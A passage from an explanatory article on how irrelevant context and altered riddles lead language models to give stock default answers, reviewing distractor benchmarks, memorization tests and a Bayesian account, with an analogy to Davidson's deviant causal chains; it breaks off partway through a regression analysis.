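# How irrelevant context and altered puzzles let a language model's default answer win, and when that answer happens to be right

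## What is a fallback answer, and why compare it with an action that goes right by accident?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes respond to a question with the stock answer to a different question that resembles it. For example, an old riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in town on Friday, spend three days there and still leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes one word, so that the cowboy leaves on Monday. This version needs no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still says Friday is the horse is answering the original riddle.

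The horse is a possible answer to the Monday version, since a horse named Friday could carry its rider out of town on a Monday. Fascendini and colleagues accept this kind of reply in the more lenient of their two scoring schemes. The reply is still a problem because the changed word had no effect on it. Across thirty pairs like this one, the nine models they tested did much worse on the altered riddles than on the originals.

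Sometimes, though, the stock answer is also correct. The output then doesn't reveal the problem, even though the details of the question did not influence it. Philosophers of action have argued for half a century about a similar case in people, in which an intention causes exactly the movement the person intended, but the person still has not made it on purpose.

### How a language model produces an answer

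A model works from a context, which is all the text it receives before it answers, including instructions, documents and earlier turns of the conversation. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any context the model computes a score, known as a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If $u_w$ is the logit of token $w$, then

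$$p(w) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_v e^{u_v}}$$

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the context and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs, so experimenters often ask a model each question many times. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. Lowering it to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59.

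Counting answers over many runs is one way to find out how far a model leans toward one of them. Reading the probabilities directly is another. Take a question from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026): someone wants to get their car washed, the car wash is 50 meters from home, and they ask whether to drive or walk. They have to drive, because the car must be there. Gemini and DeepSeek both recommended walking. To measure the strength of that preference, *The Model Says Walk* (2026) adds the word "Final:" after the question and compares the probabilities of the two possible next words:

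$$s = \log p(\text{WALK}) - \log p(\text{DRIVE})$$

This quantity is the log-odds of walking against driving. At zero, the two answers are equally probable. At 2.2, walking is about nine times as probable as driving, and at −2.2 the reverse holds. If each answer is a single token, the softmax denominator cancels and the log-odds are the difference between the two logits (0.3 for "all" against "the" in the toy case). The measure is useful for studying competing influences. For example, a short distance may raise $s$ while the need to bring the car lowers it, and the sign of $s$ shows which answer is more likely. The influences may not simply add up, but the score can show shifts that don't change the answer from "walk" to "drive" or back.

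The preferences come from training. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, runs the model over enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability $p$ of the token that actually came next, by minimizing the average of $-\log p$. If a riddle appears on many web pages with the same solution, pretraining repeatedly raises the probability of that solution after that wording. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

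Each token a model writes joins the context, so anything it writes before its answer can change the answer. Developers now train reasoning models to write out their working first, and a simple prompt can have a similar effect. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a template required the model to fill in a line headed "Task" before advising on the car wash. In all 17 runs that ended correctly, the line was mainly about the car, for example getting the car to the car wash. In the 3 runs that failed, it was about the person. The template supplied no new information, but it brought a requirement the question had left unstated into the context the model used to compute the rest of its response. There were only three failures, and the model chose the wording of the line, so some earlier leaning may have produced both the line and the answer.

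### Defaults, distractors and fallback

A default answer is the answer a model tends to give to a type of question when the details of the particular question do not decide the matter. Some defaults are memorized answers, which the model learned from a specific text. The horse named Friday is one, learned from the published solution to the well-known cowboy riddle. Others are base-rate answers, which reflect how often answers of that kind occurred in training. For example, a model trained on thousands of riddles but never this one might answer the Monday version by saying that the cowboy crossed the International Date Line, because riddles mostly have trick answers. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart from the model's output, since a famous riddle is usually also a typical one.

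Suppose the Monday version also mentions that the cowboy's brother keeps a hardware store in the next town. This detail is a distractor, meaning material in the context that has no bearing on the correct answer. Experiments are needed to show whether a distractor in the prompt makes the model's default answer more likely.

Falling back means giving a default answer to a question that needs to be worked out. In the Monday version, the model needs to count three days from Friday. It can instead fall back on the horse or the date line, whether or not the prompt mentions the brother.

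Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that looking for a catch is sound statistics if questions phrased like riddles nearly always have one. They reply that their finding holds whatever this habit is called, because the models do not check whether the particular question has a catch. Both points seem right, since a default can be a good bet over many questions without depending on the details of the one at hand.

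A fallback answer can often be correct because it is a good bet. As a control for its car-wash questions, *The Model Says Walk* includes questions about trips to a coffee shop, where the right choice is to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. A model that recommended walking for every short trip, whatever its purpose, would get the nearby coffee shop right and the nearby car wash wrong. Someone who saw only the coffee-shop answer could not tell this model from one whose answer depended on the purpose of the trip.

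### The causal theory of action and Davidson's climber

Philosophers ask what separates a person raising an arm from the arm merely going up, as it might if someone tickled them in their sleep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, the most widely accepted view is the causal theory of action, which holds that a movement is an intentional action because of its causal connection to certain mental states of the agent. Donald Davidson, the American philosopher who gave the theory its modern form in 1963, began with pairs of a desire and a belief. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He may also want a cream soda and know that Gus sells it. Either pair would make sense of the trip. Davidson held that if Larry went for the haircut and not for the soda, that is because the first pair caused him to go and the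 second did not. Later versions usually put an intention between the desire and the movement, but in outline they all hold that a bodily movement is an intentional action if and only if mental states of the right sort cause it.

Davidson (1973) also raised the best-known problem for this formula, in *Freedom to Act*. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens, though he never chose to let go and did not do so intentionally. Because a desire and a belief that favored letting go caused him to let go, the formula counts this accident as an action. Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, pairs it with Harry Frankfurt's example of a man at a party who is supposed to start a robbery by spilling his drink,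 and whose nerves make him spill it at the planned moment.

Philosophers call this basic deviance. A basic action, such as opening a hand, is one that a person does directly and not by doing something else. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, follows John Bishop in calling deviance basic when it affects the causal link between the mental states and the basic action. In another example from Davidson's essay, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. This chain goes astray only after the gunman has pulled the trigger on purpose. The climber has done nothing on purpose under any description, so by Davidson's criterion he has not acted. Schlosser, in *Bending it Like Beckham*, describes a structure that the hard cases share. A mental state that would justify an action causes an intermediate state, typically nervousness,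 which causes a movement that would have counted as the action if it had not come about this way.

Keil points out that requiring an intention as well as a desire and a belief doesn't repair the formula, because the climber could form the intention to drop the man right now and be unnerved by that intention. Davidson had already seen that adding more mental states only raises the same question of how they cause the movement. They must cause it "in the right way", and he despaired of spelling out what that way is. Other philosophers have tried to, often in terms of the agent's continuing control over the movement.

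### The parallel and its limits

The loosening of the climber's hand matched what he wanted, but his desire did not guide it. In the same way, a fallback answer about the coffee shop matches the goal of the trip without being guided by it. A goal guides an output when it keeps controlling it, so that the output would change if the goal or the circumstances required it. In both cases, an observer who checks only the result will overestimate the goal's role.

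People dispute whether language models have intentions, beliefs or desires, but the comparison requires only a goal representation, meaning whatever internal state of the model encodes what the task is meant to achieve. If some pattern of activity in the network differs reliably between "get the car washed" and "get a coffee", we can ask how that pattern affects the answer. The comparison also doesn't require anything in the model that resembles nerves.

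The comparison with the climber is also imperfect because his want caused his hand to open, whereas in many cases of fallback the model's representation of the goal may play no part in producing the answer. The words "50 meters" might produce "walk" by themselves, and the answer would then fit the goal only by coincidence. A model would resemble the climber more closely if its goal representation helped produce the answer but the content of the goal hardly mattered. For instance, the mention of an errand might mark the question as one about local trips, and the model would then give its default answer for local trips whatever the errand was. The output is "walk" in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the network.

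Both lack guidance, however, which we can test by asking whether the answer would have changed if the goal had required a different one. The test has to change the goal, not just remove it. Davidson observes that a person may do something by choice that other causes would have made him do if he hadn't chosen it. Similarly, a model's answer might depend on the purpose of a trip even though its default, with no purpose stated, would have been the same. Deleting the purpose would then leave the answer unchanged and make a guided answer look like a default.

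The test for the coffee shop question is to replace the shop with a car wash at the same distance. If the model still answers "walk", the purpose of the trip did not determine its earlier, correct answer. If it switches to "drive", that is weaker evidence that the purpose did matter, because the word "car" might make "drive" more probable by association alone. The climber fails the test as well. If he had needed to tighten his grip to get rid of the other man, for example to work a release catch, his nerves would still have made him open his hand.

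## What does irrelevant text do to a model's answers, and does the default then win?

Most experiments on distractors have measured accuracy. They give good evidence that irrelevant text can make a model answer incorrectly, but much weaker evidence about whether the model gave the default answer instead. For example, a model might get the Monday riddle wrong when the prompt mentions the cowboy's brother and his hardware store. It may have worked the store into its solution, given the default answer that Friday is the horse, or tried to count the days and miscounted. A test that records only whether the answer was right does not distinguish these errors.

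### Adding one sentence to an arithmetic problem

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems, and chose only ones that at least one of their prompting methods could already solve. They then gave each problem an extra sentence that doesn't affect the solution. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence compares Jessica's age with that of Claire's father twenty years ago, but the answer is still 24. By varying the sentence's topic, the people in it and the size of its number, the researchers produced a dataset of 58,052 problems called GSM-IC. They ran their tests on a sample of 4,000. The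 dataset is less varied than its size suggests, because every problem is a version of one of the same 100.

Their main model was code-davinci-002, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The prompt included a worked example so that the model would write out its steps, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. The model solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the versions with an added sentence. It solved 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was on another topic. The size of the number in the added sentence made little difference.

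Shi and colleagues also used a stricter standard, which counts a base problem as solved only if the model solves every version of it. The model solved 6 of the 100 base problems by that standard. The sample contains about forty versions of each base problem, though, and even a model with an independent 95% chance on each would get all forty right only 13% of the time. The fall from 95% to 72.4% is therefore the better measure of how much a typical distractor hurt.

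Those scores came from taking the model's most probable token at every step. The researchers also drew 20 solutions to each problem at random and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 solutions was correct for 99.7% of the problems. A lucky guess is unlikely when the answer could be any whole number, so the distractors had evidently made the model less likely to solve the problems without removing its ability to do so.

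The 99.7% doesn't tell us how far the odds had shifted. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in 20 is

$$1-(1-p)^{20}$$

and this reaches 99.7% when $p$ is only 0.25. The success of the majority vote implies that the model did better than that on most problems. Still, a model could keep nearly all of its ability in this sense and be wrong three times out of four for someone who asks once.

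Simple changes to the prompt recovered some of the lost accuracy. Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy to 77.8%, and giving it a worked example that contained a distractor raised it to 76.8%.

### When is a sentence irrelevant?

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on math problems with added clauses that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. The researchers called this set GSM-NoOp because the added clauses require no operation. Accuracy fell for every model they tested, and by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model.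 They also showed the models eight worked solutions to the same question, with different numbers and without the extra clause. Several models did no better, although some that were weaker on ordinary problems improved a great deal. The researchers took the results as evidence that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 replication, gives a different explanation. Apple did not release its GSM-NoOp problems, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new distractors in the same style. On the full set, accuracy dropped, as it had in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the distractors to be truly irrelevant. On those, the three models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5) lost at most about two percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

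One of the rejected clauses said that three of a basketball player's shots were later confirmed as two-pointers, not three-pointers. A model that adjusts the score for this has arguably read the problem correctly. Even with the small kiwis, a reader could wonder why anyone would mention them if they made no difference. However, a language model decided which clauses were irrelevant, so the audit may have kept the ones that language models easily ignore. A second auditor, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and the two often disagreed about borderline cases. The loss was indistinguishable from zero with either selection. This makes the original 65% hard to use as a measure of distraction, because at least part of it came from clauses that a sensible reader might have acted on.

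In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) used an automated search called CatAttack to find sentences that make models fail when appended to a math problem, whatever the problem is. The search found a piece of advice about saving money, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question that suggests a wrong answer. They counted a problem as failed if any one of the three sentences led to an error. By this measure, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 failed 4.5% of the time, against 1.5% without the sentences. The question hardly counts as irrelevant, since a person might reasonably take the suggested answer as a hint. The cat fact is irrelevant, but by itself it appears to have left R1's error rate unchanged, although the paper's abstract reports that it more than doubled errors. The experiment shows that a few appended words can make a strong model's rare errors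 more common, and that words with some apparent bearing on the answer cause most of the added errors.

### More distractors and longer problems

GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp put only one distractor in each problem, so they can't show how the damage grows as distractors are added. For *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built GSM-DC, a benchmark that let them set the number of distractors and the length of the solution separately. Each problem starts as a graph. The nodes are quantities, such as the number of supermarkets on a campus, and the arrows show which quantities determine which others. One path through the graph is the solution, and its length is the number of reasoning steps. Quantities off the path are distractors. A program turns the graph into sentences and shuffles them, so that the relevant and irrelevant ones look alike.

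The researchers gave six models problems with two to five steps and one to fifteen distractors, 100 problems for each combination. They scored every solution in three ways:

- **Step accuracy** requires every intermediate equation to be correct.
- **Path accuracy** requires the solution to use all the quantities it needs and no extraneous ones, even if it gets their values wrong.
- **Answer accuracy** looks only at the final number.

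On five-step problems, the step accuracy of Grok 3 Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen. GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. Yang and colleagues report that distractors did less damage in shorter problems, and they summarize the pattern with a power law, in which the error rate $E$ grows with the number of distractors $m$ as

$$E \propto m^{\delta}$$

For Grok 3 Beta, the estimated exponent $\delta$ rises from about 0.11 on two-step problems to about 0.49 on five-step problems. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the scores. An exponent of 0.49 means that fifteen distractors should produce 3.8 times as many errors as one, but Grok's error rate on five-step problems rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than the exponent.

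Final answers held up better than the steps that led to them. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the answer format, which the models picked up from the examples in the prompt. Luck may also have contributed, because the benchmark uses arithmetic modulo 5 to avoid large numbers. Only the remainder after division by 5 counts, so 4 × 4 equals 1 and there are only five possible answers. A model that made a mistake in its working could still get the right answer about a fifth of the time. Looking only at the final answers would therefore have overestimated how often the models solved the problem.

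The team then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 30,000 problems of this type. The table shows its step accuracy after training with no distractors and with many.

| Test problems | Trained without distractors | Trained with many distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 steps, no distractors | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| Up to 15 steps, with distractors | 35.9% | 78.0% |
| More than 15 steps, with distractors | 13.2% | 18.6% |

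Training on problems with distractors removed most of the distractors' effect without lowering accuracy on clean problems. It helped much less on problems longer than any in training. On those long problems, a model trained with only a few distractors scored 6.9%, worse than one trained with none. The experiment used one small model, and the same program generated the training and test distractors. The model may have learned to recognize that program's irrelevant sentences, which would help little with a cluttered email.

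### Whole documents and meaningless text

People often give models documents that don't contain the answer. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, measured how much this lowers accuracy when the model could have answered from memory. They used nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining text is public, and selected questions whose answers appear in that text. A version with 1.9 billion parameters answered 22.6% of a set of Google search questions correctly when given only the question, and 19.4% when an irrelevant document came first. On a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the score fell from 16.9% to 15.4%.

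The irrelevant text was an excerpt from the document that best matched the question in a keyword search but did not contain the answer, so it was usually on a related subject. Irrelevant documents also lowered accuracy when the model was given a passage containing the answer. With that passage alone, the model got 49.2% of the search questions right. One irrelevant document between the passage and the question reduced this to 44.7%, and four reduced it to 37.8%.

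We can't learn much about the best current models from ones this small, and average accuracy has become a poor guide to how irrelevant text affects the best models. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on four benchmarks. They asked each question 20 times on its own and 20 times after about 10,000 tokens of invented words made of random letters. The models' reasoning was off or at its lowest setting. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on each benchmark.

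The average was stable partly because gains and losses canceled out. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in accuracy on question $i$, the researchers measure instability as the average size of the change, whatever its direction:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

Random sampling alone would make this number positive, so they estimated that contribution and subtracted it. The remainder was as high as 13.6 points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on a set of difficult science questions. Mistral Large 3 lost an average of 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the same science questions. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models without reasoning, but it lost up to 12.2 points on its worst tenth.

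Even short or ordinary text can have this effect. As few as 10 tokens of invented words produced some instability, and so did random web pages and earlier questions and answers on unrelated subjects. Training that makes a model more accurate overall doesn't necessarily make it steadier. For Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight Google model, the loss on the worst tenth was 24.5 points after pretraining and 40.7 points in the version trained to follow instructions, although that version was much more accurate overall.

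### Which wrong answer appears?

A distracted model can use the distractor in its solution, give a default answer, or make some other error in its working. The first and third outcomes appear in one of Shi and colleagues' examples. Maria pays $8 for a bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The correct answer is $48. The added sentence says that her neighbor buys shampoo every ten months. With one prompting method, the model said Maria buys soap every ten months and answered $960. With another, it left the neighbor out of its calculation but counted twelve bars of soap instead of six, and answered $96.

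The clearest evidence is of models using the distractor in their answers. Shi and colleagues describe use of the irrelevant number as a common error, but don't give a count. The five small kiwis are another example. In one CatAttack example, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers the cost in ten months, so her monthly revenue is $4,000. When advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings was appended, the model answered $4,625. That figure can be reconstructed by treating the $2,500 she recovers each month as the 80% left after saving (2,500 ÷ 0.8 = 3,125) and then adding the expenses.

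*METER* (2026) tests whether models can pick out the cause of an event from a passage. In 55% of Qwen3 4B's errors and 46% of Gemini 3 Flash's, the model chose a fact that was true in the passage but irrelevant to the event. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) tests models that read images as well as text, and found that wrong answers mentioned the distractor much more often than right answers did. However, a model can mention a distractor without relying on it, and a hard question might lead a model both to discuss everything in view and to get the answer wrong.

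Breakdown is also well documented, though studies rarely separate it cleanly. Yang and colleagues trained a small model without distractors, and when it was tested on problems with distractors, 64.1% of its solutions failed the step test. Most of these, 58.7% of all solutions, also failed the path test. A solution can fail the path test by using an irrelevant quantity or by leaving out a necessary one, and the score doesn't distinguish between these errors. The remaining 5.4% used the right quantities but got their values wrong.

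Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify GPT-5.4's errors on questions where the meaningless text changed accuracy by more than 20%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, 62% of the errors that appeared with the added text were calculation mistakes. Random letters contain nothing that a model could use in a solution, so these mistakes look like breakdowns.

One of their categories, solving the wrong problem, is close to fallback. A model that gives the old solution to the Monday riddle has made this kind of error. It accounted for 6% of the new errors on MMLU-Pro and 19% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. But it also accounted for 21% and 31%, respectively, of the errors that disappeared when meaningless text was added. These are shares of two different groups of errors, so we can't tell from them whether the total number of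 such errors rose or fell. They do suggest that meaningless text has no general tendency to make this model answer a different question. The category is also broader than fallback, since a model can misread a problem without replacing it with a familiar one.

None of these classifications identifies default answers. Gu and colleagues scored each response as right or wrong without sorting the wrong ones, so the extra wrong answers caused by an irrelevant document could have been defaults, names from the document or nonsense. Most of the problems in the arithmetic experiments have no default answer to identify, because a question such as how much Maria spends on soap has no stock reply.

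A default can still affect the method a model uses. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models subtracted the small kiwis because similar phrases in their training data had called for subtraction, and they observed models multiplying whenever a problem mentioned a discount. Such a habit is a plausible explanation for the answer 185, but it is different from giving a stock answer in place of the calculation, since the model did the rest of the sum correctly. The arithmetic experiments therefore show that distractors get into solutions, but not that distraction makes a model fall back on a default answer.

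### Why weak evidence should favor a default

There is nevertheless a good theoretical reason to expect that it sometimes will. Suppose a question has two candidate answers, the correct one $C$ and a default $D$. Before taking the details of the question into account, a reasoner considers one of them more likely because answers of that kind are usually right. Bayes' rule gives the odds after reading the details:

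$$\frac{P(C \mid \text{details})}{P(D \mid \text{details})} = \frac{P(C)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(\text{details} \mid C)}{P(\text{details} \mid D)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the weight of the evidence.

Suppose the default is favored 9 to 1 beforehand, and the details favor the correct answer 30 to 1. The posterior odds are then 30 to 9 for the correct answer, or a probability of 77%. Now suppose a distractor interferes with the reading of the details, so that they favor the correct answer only 3 to 1. The odds become 3 to 9, and the correct answer's probability falls to 25%. The default now wins because the distractor weakened the evidence against it, even though it added no evidence for it.

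In log-odds, the multiplication becomes addition. The prior contributes −2.2 and the details contribute +3.4, so the total is +1.2 in favor of the correct answer. With the distractor, the details contribute only +1.1 and the total is −1.1.

Weakening the evidence by the same amount has a very different effect when the default is correct. In the table, the prior stays at 9 to 1 and the evidence again drops from 30 to 1 down to 3 to 1.

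| Situation | Probability of a correct answer, full evidence | With weakened evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The default is wrong, and the details count against it | 77% | 25% |
| The default is right, and the details support it | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| The default is right, but the model misreads the details as counting against it | 23% | 75% |

If this account is right, a distractor should greatly reduce accuracy on questions whose correct answer is unusual and have almost no effect on questions whose correct answer is the usual one. It should even help when the model would otherwise have abandoned a correct default. A benchmark that mixes these questions could show little change in average accuracy while many individual answers changed.

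The account is also compatible with Shi and colleagues' sampling result. In the example, distraction reduces the probability of a correct answer to 25%, but a model sampled 20 times would still produce at least one correct answer 99.7% of the time. Finding a correct answer among the samples is therefore no evidence against a strong default.

The comparison can be useful even if a language model does none of this calculation. The model's preference between two answers is a difference of logits, and we can always split that difference into a part present without the details and a part the details add. Because this split is always possible, the formula can describe almost any result after the fact. It becomes testable only when someone measures the two parts separately and checks whether a distractor shrinks the second part while leaving the first unchanged.

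### Evidence that networks have something like a prior

The closest thing to a demonstration comes from simpler networks. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets, mostly of images, and tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data. In one test they rotated handwritten digits further and further. People had often assumed that networks behave erratically on such inputs. Instead, the predictions tended to drift toward one constant output, close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input at all. If $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the training labels and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error measure used in training, this optimal constant solution is

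$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

A classifier that minimizes $-\log p$ but learns nothing from its input does best by assigning each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. If 90% of the labels were "walk" and 10% were "drive", it would assign them probabilities of 90% and 10%, which gives the prior odds of 9 to 1 in the example.

Kang and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. A layer of a network multiplies its input signal $\phi(x)$ by a weight matrix $W$, adds a constant $b$ and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, so its output is $\sigma(W\phi(x)+b)$. Training fits the weights to the signals that ordinary inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs produce signals that match the weights less well, so $W\phi(x)$ shrinks, more so in later layers, and the constants increasingly determine the output. The researchers calculated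 that the constants alone, with no signal, would produce an output close to the optimal constant solution.

This is almost exactly the process that the prior-and-evidence account needs, but the networks assigned labels or estimated numbers and were not chatbots. The only language task was classifying Amazon reviews. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network. Distractors are also often familiar text. A sentence about a neighbor's shampoo is no more unusual than the rest of a school arithmetic problem, so it's unclear why it should weaken the signal the way rotating a digit does.

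Two older studies give more direct evidence about the prior. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) replaced the text that GPT-3 was supposed to classify with a placeholder such as "N/A". The model still favored some answers over others, and correcting for that preference made it more accurate on real inputs. This measures the prior by itself, although the preference also depended on the examples in the prompt. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 on decoding messages in a simple cipher. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one. The probability of the answer affected accuracy even though the decoding procedure was the same in both cases.

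Gu and colleagues provide a newer result on frequency, using models whose entire pretraining data they could search. The models answered questions correctly more than twice as often when the answer appeared in more than 50 documents as when it appeared in one to five, except for the smallest models, which answered almost nothing correctly. However, the researchers counted documents that answered the particular question. A high count means the model had many chances to learn that fact, so the result bears on memorized answers. A base-rate answer would instead depend on how often an answer of that kind followed questions of that type.

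### Do current models behave as the account predicts?

Zhang and colleagues did not set out to test the account, but several of their results bear on it, and two are encouraging. Meaningless text helped on some questions and hurt on others, as we would expect if it weakens evidence that is sometimes misleading. It also tended to have larger effects on questions where the model's answers had varied between runs. This correlation was modest (0.21), but it persisted when the researchers measured the changes in log-odds, so it did not arise only because probabilities near 50% have more room to move.

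Other results fit poorly with the idea that added text simply weakens the evidence and lets the default win. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens of invented words had almost no correlation with the changes caused by 10,000 tokens (0.08), and for GPT-5.5 the correlation was only 0.24. If the idea were right, more text should push the same questions further in the same direction. Across pairs of models, the average correlation between changes was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. Developers train their models on much of the same web text, so one would expect the models to share many defaults and the same questions to get harder or easier for different models.

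It seems more likely that meaningless text disturbs the computation in ways that depend on the model and the text, and that close decisions are the easiest to change. This may not hold for every kind of question. Exam questions written by experts usually lack the strong pull toward one answer that a famous riddle has, and a model with little prior preference has no particular answer to fall back on when the evidence is weakened.

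Irrelevant text may also weaken the evidence a model gathers by shortening its reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models write shorter reasoning before they answer when given a long irrelevant context. But *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that distractors resembling the question made reasoning longer and accuracy lower.

A direct test would use questions with a strong default that the experimenter knows in advance. It would first measure how much the model favors the default when the decisive details are missing, then add a distractor to two versions of each question, one where the default is right and one where it is wrong. The prior-and-evidence account predicts that accuracy will drop sharply only where the default is wrong, and that most of the new errors will be the default answer. If the errors instead contained pieces of the distractor, or were spread over many answers,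 they would have another cause. School arithmetic is a poor source of such questions, but famous riddles would work much better because their published solutions show which default to expect.

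## Why do models solve the familiar puzzle instead of the altered one?

Researchers usually test models on well-known riddles with a paired test, which asks a question in two nearly identical versions with different correct answers and checks whether the model's answer changes. The second version is an altered puzzle, a familiar puzzle changed slightly so that its well-known solution no longer applies. Models often give the well-known solution anyway. They may be recalling the puzzle, treating anything that sounds like a riddle as a trick question, or treating the change as a misprint. A wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell which.

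### Thirty riddles without their tricks

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. One original describes something that lives if you feed it and dies if you give it water, and the answer is fire. In the altered version, water makes it thrive, so a plant is an acceptable answer. The researchers gave nine models all 60 original and altered riddles ten times each, using a fresh conversation each time, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also gave 100 adults six riddles each on paper, three original and three altered.

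The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. People did the reverse, with 50.5% and 80.5%.

The scoring also recorded whether each response looked for a trick or took the question at face value. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that was not there. The changed words had some effect, because the models looked for tricks in 82.7% of responses to genuine riddles but only 49.7% of responses to altered ones. However, this category covers any trick, so it doesn't separate the published solution from a trick the model invented.

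The comparison with people is less informative than it looks. The models had probably seen many of these riddles with their solutions, whereas most participants were apparently reading them for the first time, and the researchers discarded the eight responses from people who already knew the riddle. Someone who knows the riddle whose answer is a horse named Friday might also give that answer to the Monday version. Each participant also saw both kinds of item and could notice that some questions were straightforward, while the models were given each item separately. The human scores are still evidence that ordinary readers can answer most of the altered riddles.

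### Did the models remember the riddles?

To find out, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle's words and asked it to continue the text word for word. In a pilot, they had found that the first 20% was often too short to identify the riddle, and that after 60% little remained except a closing question such as "How is that possible?", which a model could guess without knowing the riddle.

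They then compared each continuation with the real text using a measure called ROUGE-L. If $L$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, and the two texts have $g$ and $r$ words, the score is

$$F = \frac{2L}{g+r}$$

A ten-word continuation scores 0.8 if it shares eight words, in order, with the real ten-word continuation. The researchers counted scores of 0.8 or higher as nearly verbatim. All nine models scored that high on the riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears, but on some other riddles no model did.

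| Model | Riddles recalled nearly verbatim | Correct, genuine | Correct, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
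| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Excluding Gemini 3.1 Pro, the three models that recited the fewest riddles did best on the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the genuine riddles and worst on the altered ones.

Nine models are too few to rest much on, so the more important analysis works riddle by riddle. For each model and riddle, let $m$ be the recall score, measured in standard deviations, and $p$ the probability of a correct answer. The researchers fitted

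$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta m + u_{\text{model}} + v_{\text{riddle}}$$

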